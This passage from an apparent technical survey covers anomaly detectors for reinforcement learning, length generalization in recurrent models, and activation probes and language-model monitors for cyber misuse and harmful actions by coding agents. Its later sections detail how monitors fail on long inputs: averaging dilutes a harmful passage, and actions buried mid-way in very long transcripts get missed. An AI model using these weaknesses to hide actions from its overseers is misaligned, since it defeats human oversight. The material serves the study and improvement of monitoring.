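A large prediction error may mean only that a transition is hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a possible remedy in November 2026. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model $q_f$ that predicts the next state and an inverse model $q_r$ that reconstructs the previous one. It then compares how well the two models explain each transition:

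$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

They hoped that ordinary difficulty would affect both terms and cancel out, leaving a contrast that would reveal faults. The score measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that step of the episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

One study tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main comparison used four faults: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the observations, and a stuck actuator. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, 0.905 for DEXTER and 0.900 for DEXTER+C.

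However, the forward-inverse contrast didn't improve detection. A version with the same design but only the forward model did not differ significantly in AUROC and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. It also did significantly better on AUPRC, a measure that puts more weight on the precision of alarms. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version. They note that without it as a control, they would have credited the contrast for ACTI's first place.

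Other parts of the design did help. At a medium fault severity, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using only the latest one raised AUROC by 0.040 but delayed alarms by four steps. Adjusting for what is normal at each step of the episode raised AUROC by another 0.009 and made alarms come 16 steps sooner. Recent history was therefore useful even though these tests didn't involve correlated noise. Which history a detector uses matters more than how much, since DEXTER's ten-step windows did worse on average than PEDM's single transitions.

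A detector that uses only a window of observations can miss a delay in them. In one test on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the detector received each observation several steps late. A delayed sequence of observations looks like a normal one, but it no longer matches the agent's actions. DEXTER, which doesn't use actions, had an AUROC of 0.51, while a simple model that predicts the next state from the current state and action reached 0.69.

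### Elapsed time can pass for detection

Anomaly scores can change as an episode progresses, even in normal runs. For example, a lander behaves differently near the ground than high above it, and its movements near the ground may be harder to predict. The phase of the episode is therefore another context that a score may not account for.

This can distort the AUROC because faults in these experiments usually last until the end of the episode, so anomalous steps come later than normal ones. If a researcher compares steps within each run, as Danesh and Fern did, a score that just counts steps gets a perfect AUROC.

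Mittag and colleagues measured this effect in *OOD-RL-Bench* by labelling the last two-thirds of fault-free LunarLander runs as anomalous. A detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these false labels. When they compared scores from faulty runs with scores from normal runs at the same time steps, that detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

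In the November study, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, also distinguished early from late steps in fault-free runs. DEXTER didn't, so this problem probably doesn't explain its success with correlated noise. The problem did exaggerate the benefit of using actions. In a pilot with one agent and comparisons within episodes, including the action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With ten agents per environment and comparisons at matched times, the gain was 0.01.

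In robotics, the length of a run can reveal its outcome. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the score of a published robot failure monitor with a clock that used no sensors. On a task where a robot pushes an object into place, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with the monitor's 0.712. Successful runs stopped as soon as the robot finished, while failed ones continued to the time limit, so an alarm late in the run was nearly always correct. The clock matched or beat the monitor on four of five tasks.

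But a clock isn't a useful early warning. When Li and colleagues used a measure that rewards early alarms, the clock never did significantly better than the monitor. When they compared only the pushing-task runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.533, barely better than guessing.

### The missing test: correlation as normal behaviour

In the DEXTER and DEEDEE experiments, detectors are trained on independent noise, and correlation is the fault they must detect. The results show that a detector that ignores history can miss a change in correlation, but they provide little evidence about false alarms in systems where correlation is normal.

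The normal runs contain some dependence over time. For example, a cart's position is always close to its previous position, and the detectors learn this from the training data. But in these tasks the observed state accounts for most of that dependence. The tests don't include normal behaviour that depends on something unobserved, such as a sensor whose error always drifts (Mysore simulated one to test the Markov Violation Score) or a server that sometimes runs a backup.

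Suppose a sensor's normal error is the same size as DEXTER's training noise but is correlated from one step to the next. The noise-only result implies that a DEXTER+C detector trained on independent noise would raise a false alarm after about 20 steps, because it couldn't distinguish the sensor's readings from the benchmark's anomaly. Training on data from this sensor should remove most of these false alarms, but it might also make real faults harder to detect. The experiments don't measure that trade-off.

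The reported false positive rates don't settle the question either. Nasvytis and colleagues aim for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes but don't report the rate on new normal episodes. In the November study, most detectors flagged about 5% of steps in new normal episodes, as intended. But those episodes came from the same agents and conditions as the calibration data, so a detector can meet its target on them and still raise an alarm whenever a normal but unfamiliar mode begins.

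*OOD-RL-Bench* and the November study both include a regime switch and label it as a fault. In factories and vehicles, however, a different regime may be valid but uncommon. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) argues that a single autoencoder trained on many regimes tends to raise alarms on the rare but valid ones, which makes operators trust it less.

Some recent robotics experiments measure false alarms more directly. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a successful run as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point. It separately reports alarms raised before a failure starts, so they don't count as detections. The experiment uses 19 successful runs per task for calibration, the fewest that can support its 5% target for false alarms under the $1/(n+1)$ rule.

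Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, recorded ten household and industrial tasks on real robots, including harmless anomalies as well as failures. Their detector compares each camera image with every stage of the demonstrations and bases its anomaly score on the closest match, so slowness alone doesn't make a robot look anomalous. When the score is too high, a vision-language model classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task.

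On these recordings, the first stage detected anomalies of any kind with an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.652 for the next-best method. In a soldering example, the vision-language model filtered out some false alarms but also a few real failures. The harmless anomalies that Rolland and colleagues describe, such as a person walking past in the background, come close to the missing test. But they still depart from the demonstrations, whereas a drifting sensor or a recurring backup is part of normal operation.

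## Does giving the detector a recurrent memory solve the problem?

A recurrent memory solves part of the problem. It gives a detector a running summary of the whole past without requiring anyone to know the system's transition probabilities. But the network learns to build that summary from training sequences of limited length, and the summary can become inaccurate on longer ones.

### A learned substitute for the belief state

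A recurrent network has a fixed-size state $h_t$, which it computes from the previous state and the newest input. As Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out, the belief state follows the same pattern. For an agent that takes action $a_{t-1}$ and then observes $o_t$,

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

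Bayes' rule determines $f$, but the network has to learn its update $u$ through training. In the server example, a recurrent state of one number would be enough if the network learned the right $u$. Each update takes the same amount of computation at step 100,000 as at step 10.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in tasks where the researchers could calculate or approximate the true belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's state and the belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This mutual information rose during training, and agents with more of it earned more reward. However, the network's mutual information with beliefs about hidden variables that didn't matter to the task fell. A memory trained to earn reward can therefore miss a fault that hasn't yet affected reward,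 as the lambda discrepancy can.

Predicting the next observation is a more suitable training goal for a monitor's network. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained several kinds of network on symbols from known hidden processes. A fixed linear formula could then convert each network's internal activations into the correct belief. The formula fitted poorly for networks with random weights, so training must have produced the match. Still, training a network to predict doesn't push it to store information that has no effect on future readings in the training data. For example, a network trained on the server's healthy backups need not track how long a backup has been running, which is what reveals a hung one.

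### When a sequence outlasts the training data

The exact belief update works on a sequence of any length. The belief about the server's state moves through the same range of values after 100,000 readings as after 100. A learned update isn't guaranteed to work on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this failure in recurrent language models, including Mamba and its successor Mamba-2. These models read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predict the next. At their core is the recurrence

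$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ what the model reads out. Earlier tokens can affect the output only through $h_t$, which starts at zero.

To measure how well a model predicts at each point in a text, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu use position-wise perplexity:

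$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = \exp\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})\big].$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the average runs over many texts. The quantity inside the brackets is the surprise score from the first section. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

More context should never make prediction harder, so a good model's perplexity should fall or stay level as a sequence gets longer. The released Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and their perplexity rose beyond that length. Training on longer sequences helped, but larger models needed longer training sequences. More training on short sequences made the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters failed on long sequences only after training on more than 7.5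 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. An engineer could therefore test a lightly trained prototype on long sequences and miss a problem that appears only with further training.

#### Effective remembrance

A model that used only its most recent 2,048 tokens would have no trouble with longer texts. The earlier tokens must therefore be interfering. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measure their influence by deleting them and checking how much the prediction changes. For a prediction made at position $T$, the effective remembrance of everything before position $t$ is

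$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_{v} \big|\, q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \,\big|,$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. This is the total variation distance between the prediction from the full text and the prediction from the text after $t$, so 0 means that the deleted tokens made no difference.

The server example shows healthy values of effective remembrance. After a long run of high loads followed by one low load, the full history gives a 47.3% chance of high load at the next step, while a monitor restarted with only the last two readings gives 26.8%. The difference, 0.205, is the effective remembrance of the older readings. It drops to 0.01 if the monitor keeps three readings. Distant history should matter less over time unless it contains something lasting, such as a permission.

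Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested Mamba-2 at position 8,192, four times its training length, and found that the first tokens still strongly influenced the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions. In ordinary text, the first few tokens should hardly affect a prediction thousands of tokens later. The model was carrying over too much from the start of the text, which damaged its handling of recent tokens.

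### States the model never saw in training

Their explanation is the unexplored states hypothesis. A model trained on 2,048 tokens from a zero state learns to make predictions only from the states that arise in the first 2,048 steps. If the recurrence later produces states with a different distribution, training doesn't ensure that the model will predict well from them.

In the Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the states nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Most of the change came from a few parts of the state.

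This can happen even when the input's statistics stay the same. Suppose the memory is a single number, $h_t = 0.9999\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, with independent inputs of constant variance. The standard deviation of $h_t$ eventually levels off, but it has reached only 58% of its final value at step 2,048 and 90% at step 8,192. If the coefficient were 1, so that the memory kept every input in full, the standard deviation would double between those two steps and keep growing.

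Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the hypothesis by changing the state from which training sequences start. They trained released Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps with each of four kinds of starting state, then evaluated them on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slightly better | still fails | still fails |
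| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | much better | much better | still fails |
| Final state of a different sequence | works | works | works |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | works | works | works |

The closer the starting states were to those that long texts produce, the better the models did. The third method, called state passing, extended the usable length from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with about 500 steps of further training, or 0.1% of the original amount. It also reduced the excessive influence of early tokens. It worked without training on continuous long texts, which suggests that the models had lacked training on the states that long texts produce rather than on the texts themselves.

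After retraining with state passing, the spread of the model's state stayed roughly constant beyond the training length. The state was larger than the original model's at almost every position, so the improvement didn't come from keeping the state small.

### Is training length the whole explanation?

Other researchers have blamed the size of the state. According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model whose state is too large for its training length can store everything it sees in training, so it never learns to forget. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) varied the number of state dimensions and found little support for this. Performance collapsed at roughly four times the training length whatever the size of the state.

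*Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which play the same role as the 0.9999 in the one-number memory. Values near 1 let the state grow for a long time, while values near 0 make it forget almost immediately. Rescaling these values in trained models improved performance on long texts. This explanation is compatible with the one based on unexplored states, since slow growth is one way to reach such states.

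Kamber and Parhi (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*. They trained small linear recurrent networks to predict the readings of a system with four hidden variables and two observed ones. The training sequences had 4, 8 or 16 prediction steps, and the test sequences had 10,000. The exact belief update for this kind of system is known (the Kalman filter), so they could compare each network with the best possible predictor.

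The network's prediction is a weighted sum of past readings. Training on 16 steps determines the weights on the latest 16 readings but not on the 17th. The network still gives the 17th a weight, which depends on its recurrent matrix. If such weights grow by 1% per step, they are 2.7 times larger after 100 steps and about 21,000 times larger after 1,000. Kamber and Parhi prove that networks that make the same optimal predictions within the training length can behave in arbitrarily different ways beyond it.

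Kamber and Parhi got different networks depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. At the two lowest rates they highlight, the networks stayed close to the Kalman filter over the long test. At higher rates, the error either settled above the best possible level or grew without limit. All of these networks had the same training length, so Kamber and Parhi conclude that length alone can't explain the failure. The hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form, in which unexplored states make failure possible and the details of training determine whether it happens. More importantly for an engineer, no test at the training length could have distinguished the networks that stayed accurate from those that failed.

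Newer designs may be much less affected. Kamber and Parhi also ran released Mamba models on texts of 131,072 tokens. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude for both Mamba-1 models and one of the Mamba-2 models. For Mamba-3, which was also trained on 2,048-token sequences, perplexity in the second half of the text was only 8% to 12% higher than near token 2,048. With 256 test sequences, they couldn't confidently distinguish that rise from noise.

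#### What the state forgets

A recurrent state can also fail by losing information. Researchers test this by hiding a passkey, a short number, in filler text and asking the model for it at the end. In *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), a Mamba-based model trained on 1,024 tokens retrieved 76% of passkeys from texts of 2,000 tokens but only 22% from texts of 16,000. A comparison model that used attention, and so could look back at every earlier token, retrieved 12% and 0%.

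Training can improve on these figures. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a Mamba-2 model specifically on passkeys, using realistic noise as the starting state, and it retrieved them perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. But they knew what the model would have to remember, whereas a monitor's designers usually don't know in advance which early event will matter. If the monitor's state has lost that event, it may miss a failure that only the event would reveal.

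### Length itself can raise an alarm

These findings suggest that a recurrent detector could raise a false alarm just because a sequence is long. This is an inference, since Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied language models, not anomaly detectors. The inference applies most directly to two kinds of score.

One kind measures how far the recurrent state is from its normal values. Suppose an engineer uses states from the first 2,048 steps to set limits three standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation of a normally distributed component later doubles, the limits are only 1.5 of the new standard deviations from the mean, and the component crosses them on 13% of normal steps instead of 0.27%. The state-passing result shows that a large state can be harmless, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the predictions have become worse.

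Setting a separate limit for each position may not be enough. Lu and colleagues measured state sizes in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on two collections of text. In mathematical writing, the largest value jumped from 175 at 2,000 tokens to 893 at 4,000. In books, it was still 166 at 4,000 tokens and jumped to 876 at 8,000. A limit based on 4,000-token book texts would therefore flag ordinary mathematical writing of the same length.

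The other kind of score is surprise, which rises with perplexity. Even a small rise matters if the detector adds up scores with CUSUM. The 8% to 12% increase in perplexity in the Mamba-3 test adds 0.08 to 0.11 to the average surprise per token. If the detector's allowance is 0.05 per token, its sum would drift upward by about 270 to 630 every 10,000 tokens and eventually cross any threshold.

In an experiment, this error could also pass for good detection, like the elapsed-time effect that Mittag and colleagues measured in reinforcement learning tests.

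### A recurrent monitor in use

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI described the Iris Cyber Probe, a recurrent monitor designed to detect when someone uses the company's language model, Beam, for harmful hacking (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). This activation probe is a small classifier that reads Beam's internal activations and gives every token a harm score. Unlike most detectors discussed so far, it learns from labelled examples of harm as well as normal behaviour.

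Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateless if it scores each token from the current activation alone, and stateful if it also uses information from earlier positions. A stateless probe still has indirect access to history, because Beam computes the current activation using the earlier tokens. That activation can carry something like a belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models sequences from hidden Markov models and recovered the correct beliefs from the activations with a linear probe, but a probe fitted to one hidden Markov model worked poorly on another with very different probabilities. Comparing stateless and stateful probes therefore measures only the benefit of adding memory to what the activation already carries.

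The Iris probe compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features and passes them to a minGRU, a simplified recurrent unit that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its standard form,

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

The candidate $\tilde h_t$ and the gate $g_t$ depend only on the current input, and $\odot$ means each component has its own gate, between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old memory, and a gate near 1 replaces it. Because the new state is always a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, it can't grow without limit as a running sum can. It can still forget, however, because a token retains half its weight 100,000 tokens later only if the gate averages no more than about 0.000007 in between.

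The probe's state has 128 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can store about 120 tokens exactly from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the probe has to learn which information to keep. But its computation per token stays constant as the session grows. A probe with full attention over the past would need about 150 times as much computation for a session of 200,000 tokens, based on the operation counts from Alfano and colleagues.

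#### Where the memory helped

Alfano and colleagues divided recorded sessions, which they call traces, into chunks that each contain one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled about a million chunks as harmful or harmless for training. They set each probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, then tested the probe on 6,282 new traces. The comparison includes a stateless multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary neural network.

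| Probe | Memory of its own | Harmful chunks detected | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful traces detected | Benign traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (minGRU) | yes | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 93.3% | 12.05% | 94.7% | 6.25% |
| MLP | no | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 5.27% |

Memory helped a lot in finding the harmful chunks but little in deciding whether a trace contained any harm. A stateless probe needs only one clear sign of harm to flag a trace, and it usually finds one. It is more likely to miss a step that looks harmless without the earlier request. In one trace that Alfano and colleagues chose as an illustration, the Iris probe detected all eight harmful chunks, while the MLP missed four later ones in which the model was assisting.

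Part of the gap in chunk detection comes from the thresholds, since the Iris probe also flagged more benign chunks. But the Iris probe still had the higher AUROC, 0.884 against 0.835, when the comparison was restricted to false positive rates below 10% of chunks. Memory wasn't the only difference between the two detectors, because the MLP also read a different layer of Beam.

With 10,000 labelled chunks, the minGRU and the MLP performed about equally, and the minGRU pulled ahead as the training set grew. But memory didn't make up for missing contexts in the training data in this case. A minGRU trained only on synthetic sessions scored 0.698 on real and purchased ones, using the same restricted AUROC, while an MLP trained on a similar number of chunks from all sources scored 0.774.

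The training labels also affect what the memory stores. When Alfano and colleagues trained minGRU probes with one label per trace, the probes became slightly better at recognising harmful traces but much worse at locating the harm. In one matched pair, the score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641. Labelling whole traces does not train a probe to lower its score when the model refuses a harmful request.

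Even with chunk labels, the Iris probe flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful traces, compared with 0.80% of chunks in entirely benign traces. Its memory of a harmful request may cause it to flag a harmless reply. But when Alfano and colleagues inspected these alarms, many of the chunks appeared harmful, so some were probably mislabeled.

#### Sessions longer than the training limit

The probe's training sequences had at most 221,184 tokens, and its state started at zero in each of them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu would expect a model trained this way to have trouble on longer sequences. Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe on 3,217 benign coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens, more than four times the training limit.

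The probe flagged 18 of these sessions (0.56%) and the MLP flagged 21 (0.65%), a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the Iris probe also flagged fewer than the MLP, but the uncertainty was again large. A recurrent state therefore doesn't have to cause many false alarms on long inputs. The minGRU's bounded update may help, and so may training the probe to give low scores to benign chunks late in long sessions.

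Alfano and colleagues grouped 37,963 chunks from synthetic sessions by the number of tokens that came before them. Both the probes and the language models used as classifiers did worse as that number grew, although the Iris probe had the highest estimated score in every group. Only 29 traces reached 128,000 preceding tokens, so the estimate for the longest group is imprecise.

Alfano and colleagues caution that late chunks also differ in content from early ones, so length alone may not explain the decline. Since the decline also affected classifiers without a recurrent state, forgetting in the minGRU can't be the whole explanation. They don't report a more direct test, which would score the same chunk after prefixes of different lengths, much as effective remembrance compares predictions with and without the early text.

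## How does context length change what monitors of language models catch?

A monitor that scores a language model's input token by token has to combine the scores into one decision about the whole input, a step called pooling. Pooling can make the monitor less accurate on long inputs even if every token keeps the score it would have had in a short one. Averaging the scores gives a short harmful passage less weight as the input grows, and taking the maximum gives harmless text more chances to raise a false alarm.

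### Averages dilute and maxima accumulate

Suppose a monitor averages its scores over all tokens, and an input of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens. The passage then has a weight of 1 in 9,000. If each of its tokens scores 10 standard deviations above normal, it raises the average by only about 0.0011 standard deviations. Chance alone moves the average by about that much, since the average of 900,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900{,}000} \approx 0.0011$. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the same passage would raise the average by one standard deviation, about 32 times the chance variation.

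Real scores aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A long session about network security will probably score higher throughout than one about web design. The topic is a latent context that can easily move the average more than the passage does.

A monitor that uses the highest token score doesn't dilute the passage. But suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. If tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless input of $n$ tokens is

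$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n,$$

which is 1% for 10,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms come in bunches. With bunches of ten, the figure for the long input falls to about 9%.

A monitor that uses the maximum token score is easier to fix than one that uses the average. To restore a 1% false-alarm rate at 900,000 independent tokens, an engineer needs a threshold that harmless tokens cross about once in 90 million. If scores were normally distributed, this would raise the threshold only from 4.8 to 5.6 standard deviations, still far below the passage's 10. The right threshold is hard to find because it depends on the rarest harmless scores. By the $1/(n+1)$ rule, the engineer needs at least 99 long harmless inputs to set it. No threshold on the average works well, because the passage's effect is now too small to distinguish from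 chance variation.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens should count more:

$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot y_j}}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$. The learned vector $q$ determines the token's weight, and $v$ determines its score. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 99 times the weight of a harmless one. The 100 harmful tokens then account for half of the total weight in a 10,000-token input, but 1.1% in the long input.

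| Tokens in the input | Passage's share of a plain average | Passage's share of the attention-weighted average | False alarm chance of a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | 0.011% | 1.1% | 59% |

For a harmful passage of about 100 tokens to make up half of a probe's weighted average over 900,000 tokens, each harmful token would need about 9,000 times the weight of a harmless one. A probe can do well on short inputs without learning such a large ratio.

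### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) reports tests of these pooling methods on inputs of about this length. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples, almost all short, were made up of 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns.

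Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They set the thresholds on short prompts and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For the long tests, they added whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table compares results on short and long inputs. The last three rows show results for language models that read the input text and give a verdict.

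| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Maximum probe | 0.3% | 15.31% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
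| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 9.74% | 1.72% | 4.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.01% | 0.2% | 13.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.37% | 0.2% | 55.41% |

The linear probe with a plain average worked reasonably well on short prompts but was almost useless on long ones. The 20-head maximum probe, which adds up the maxima of 20 separate scores, made the opposite error. It missed no long attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 1.12% on short inputs to 82.14% on long ones. That is roughly the rate expected if each long input gave it 150 separate chances to raise a false alarm, each as likely as on a short input. The version with fewer heads had a false positive rate of only 7.76% on long inputs, and Kramár and colleagues report that some maximum-based probes varied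 widely between training runs, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the particular probe.

An attention probe trained without long inputs flagged no harmless long inputs and missed 87.88% of long attacks, as the dilution calculation would suggest. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. Training on long inputs reduced the misses to 1.34%, so the design can handle them. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

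#### Windows as a cheaper fix

The windowed attention probe gets close to this result with short training data alone. It calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of $w = 10$ tokens,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its weight, and then takes the highest of these averages. A harmful passage of 100 tokens fills many windows completely, however long the input is. A single harmless token with a high score usually has less effect, because the window averages it with its neighbours.

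AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, reached a similar solution. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and both designs that Kramár and colleagues selected for comparison rely on maxima. The weighted average of all test errors was 2.53% for the later design, 2.64% for the windowed probe and 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long inputs.

The contrast between 3% and 99% is reliable, but the differences among the best monitors are too small to rank them. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they overlapped with the training data, which left 436. Nearly all the miss rates in the last column are multiples of 1/231, so the test probably used 231 attacks. If so, the windowed probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14.

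The probe with a ten-token window missed 26.25% of attacks that develop over several turns, while the ordinary attention probe, which pools over the whole conversation, missed 35.91%. As with stateless probes, a short window doesn't remove all history. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so a lack of examples is at least as likely a cause of the windowed probe's misses as its short window.

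A probe can raise a false alarm over text that looks harmful in isolation but is harmless in context. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that misclassify strategic discussion within a game as harmful intent because they react to isolated keywords. It proposes a pooling method, SC-TopK, that combines evidence from more of the conversation and correctly classifies the examples as harmless.

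The Iris Cyber Probe flags a session if any part of it scores too high, but still raised few false alarms in very long sessions. One possible reason is that Alfano and colleagues trained it with extra emphasis on the highest-scoring tokens in harmless passages.

### Language models that read the whole transcript

A language model used as a monitor has no explicit pooling formula, but it can also do worse on long inputs. In the DeepMind tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), an earlier study from the database company Chroma, reported a general but uneven decline in performance as the inputs to deliberately simple tasks grew longer.

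In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested how context length affects monitors of coding agents. Transcripts from these agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether a transcript contained harmful actions, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring.

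In one test, models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original transcripts. This ratio doesn't show how high the miss rate is. A monitor whose miss rate rose from 2% to 60% would have a ratio of 30, and one whose miss rate rose from 30% to 60% would have a ratio of 2, but both would end up missing 60% of the dangerous actions.

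A second test used an obviously harmful command in an otherwise harmless session. All three models missed it more often in long transcripts, and none caught every case.

The position of the harmful action mattered as well as the length of the transcript. Detection was worst when the action was in the middle, especially for a model that didn't use extended reasoning. In one setting with harmless activity before and after the action, that model's detection rate fell to 5%. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

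#### Partial remedies

More reasoning usually reduced the miss rate. However, GPT-5.4 didn't benefit from a larger reasoning budget in the test with 800,000 tokens of earlier activity, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget.

Martin and Roger also inserted, after every tool call, a reminder to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtle actions when there were 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side.

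Another remedy is to run the monitor at several points during a session, so that some checks come soon after a harmful action. More frequent checks improved detection, but the monitor has to read more tokens. Suppose it checks an 800,000-token session every 50,000 tokens and rereads from the start each time. Over 16 checks, it reads 6.8 million tokens, 8.5 times as many as in a single check at the end.

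Repeated checks can also increase false alarms, just as taking the maximum over more tokens does. If each of the 16 checks had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text.

Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, with mixed results. Training on obvious harmful commands greatly improved detection of similar commands but produced no statistically significant gain on the subtle actions. Training on artificial company records, such as spending approvals, slightly improved detection of the commands but worsened detection of the subtle actions.

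#### How far the result extends

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts so that the models would flag fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely, because the models answered only "true" or "false". They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. The miss rate may be higher on long inputs partly because the models are less likely to answer "true" to any long input. If so, a monitor that outputs scores could catch some of the missed cases with a lower threshold. Testing this would require false positive rates for each length.

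Their harmful actions also took up only a short part of each transcript. Evidence spread across a whole session could be harder for a monitor to combine.

Newer models have replaced all three that Alfano and colleagues tested. The decline they saw deeper into sessions also affected newer models (GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), but only in sessions of up to about 221,000 tokens. This result doesn't show how well current models would perform after 800,000 tokens.

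### Can a long context make a monitor too suspicious?

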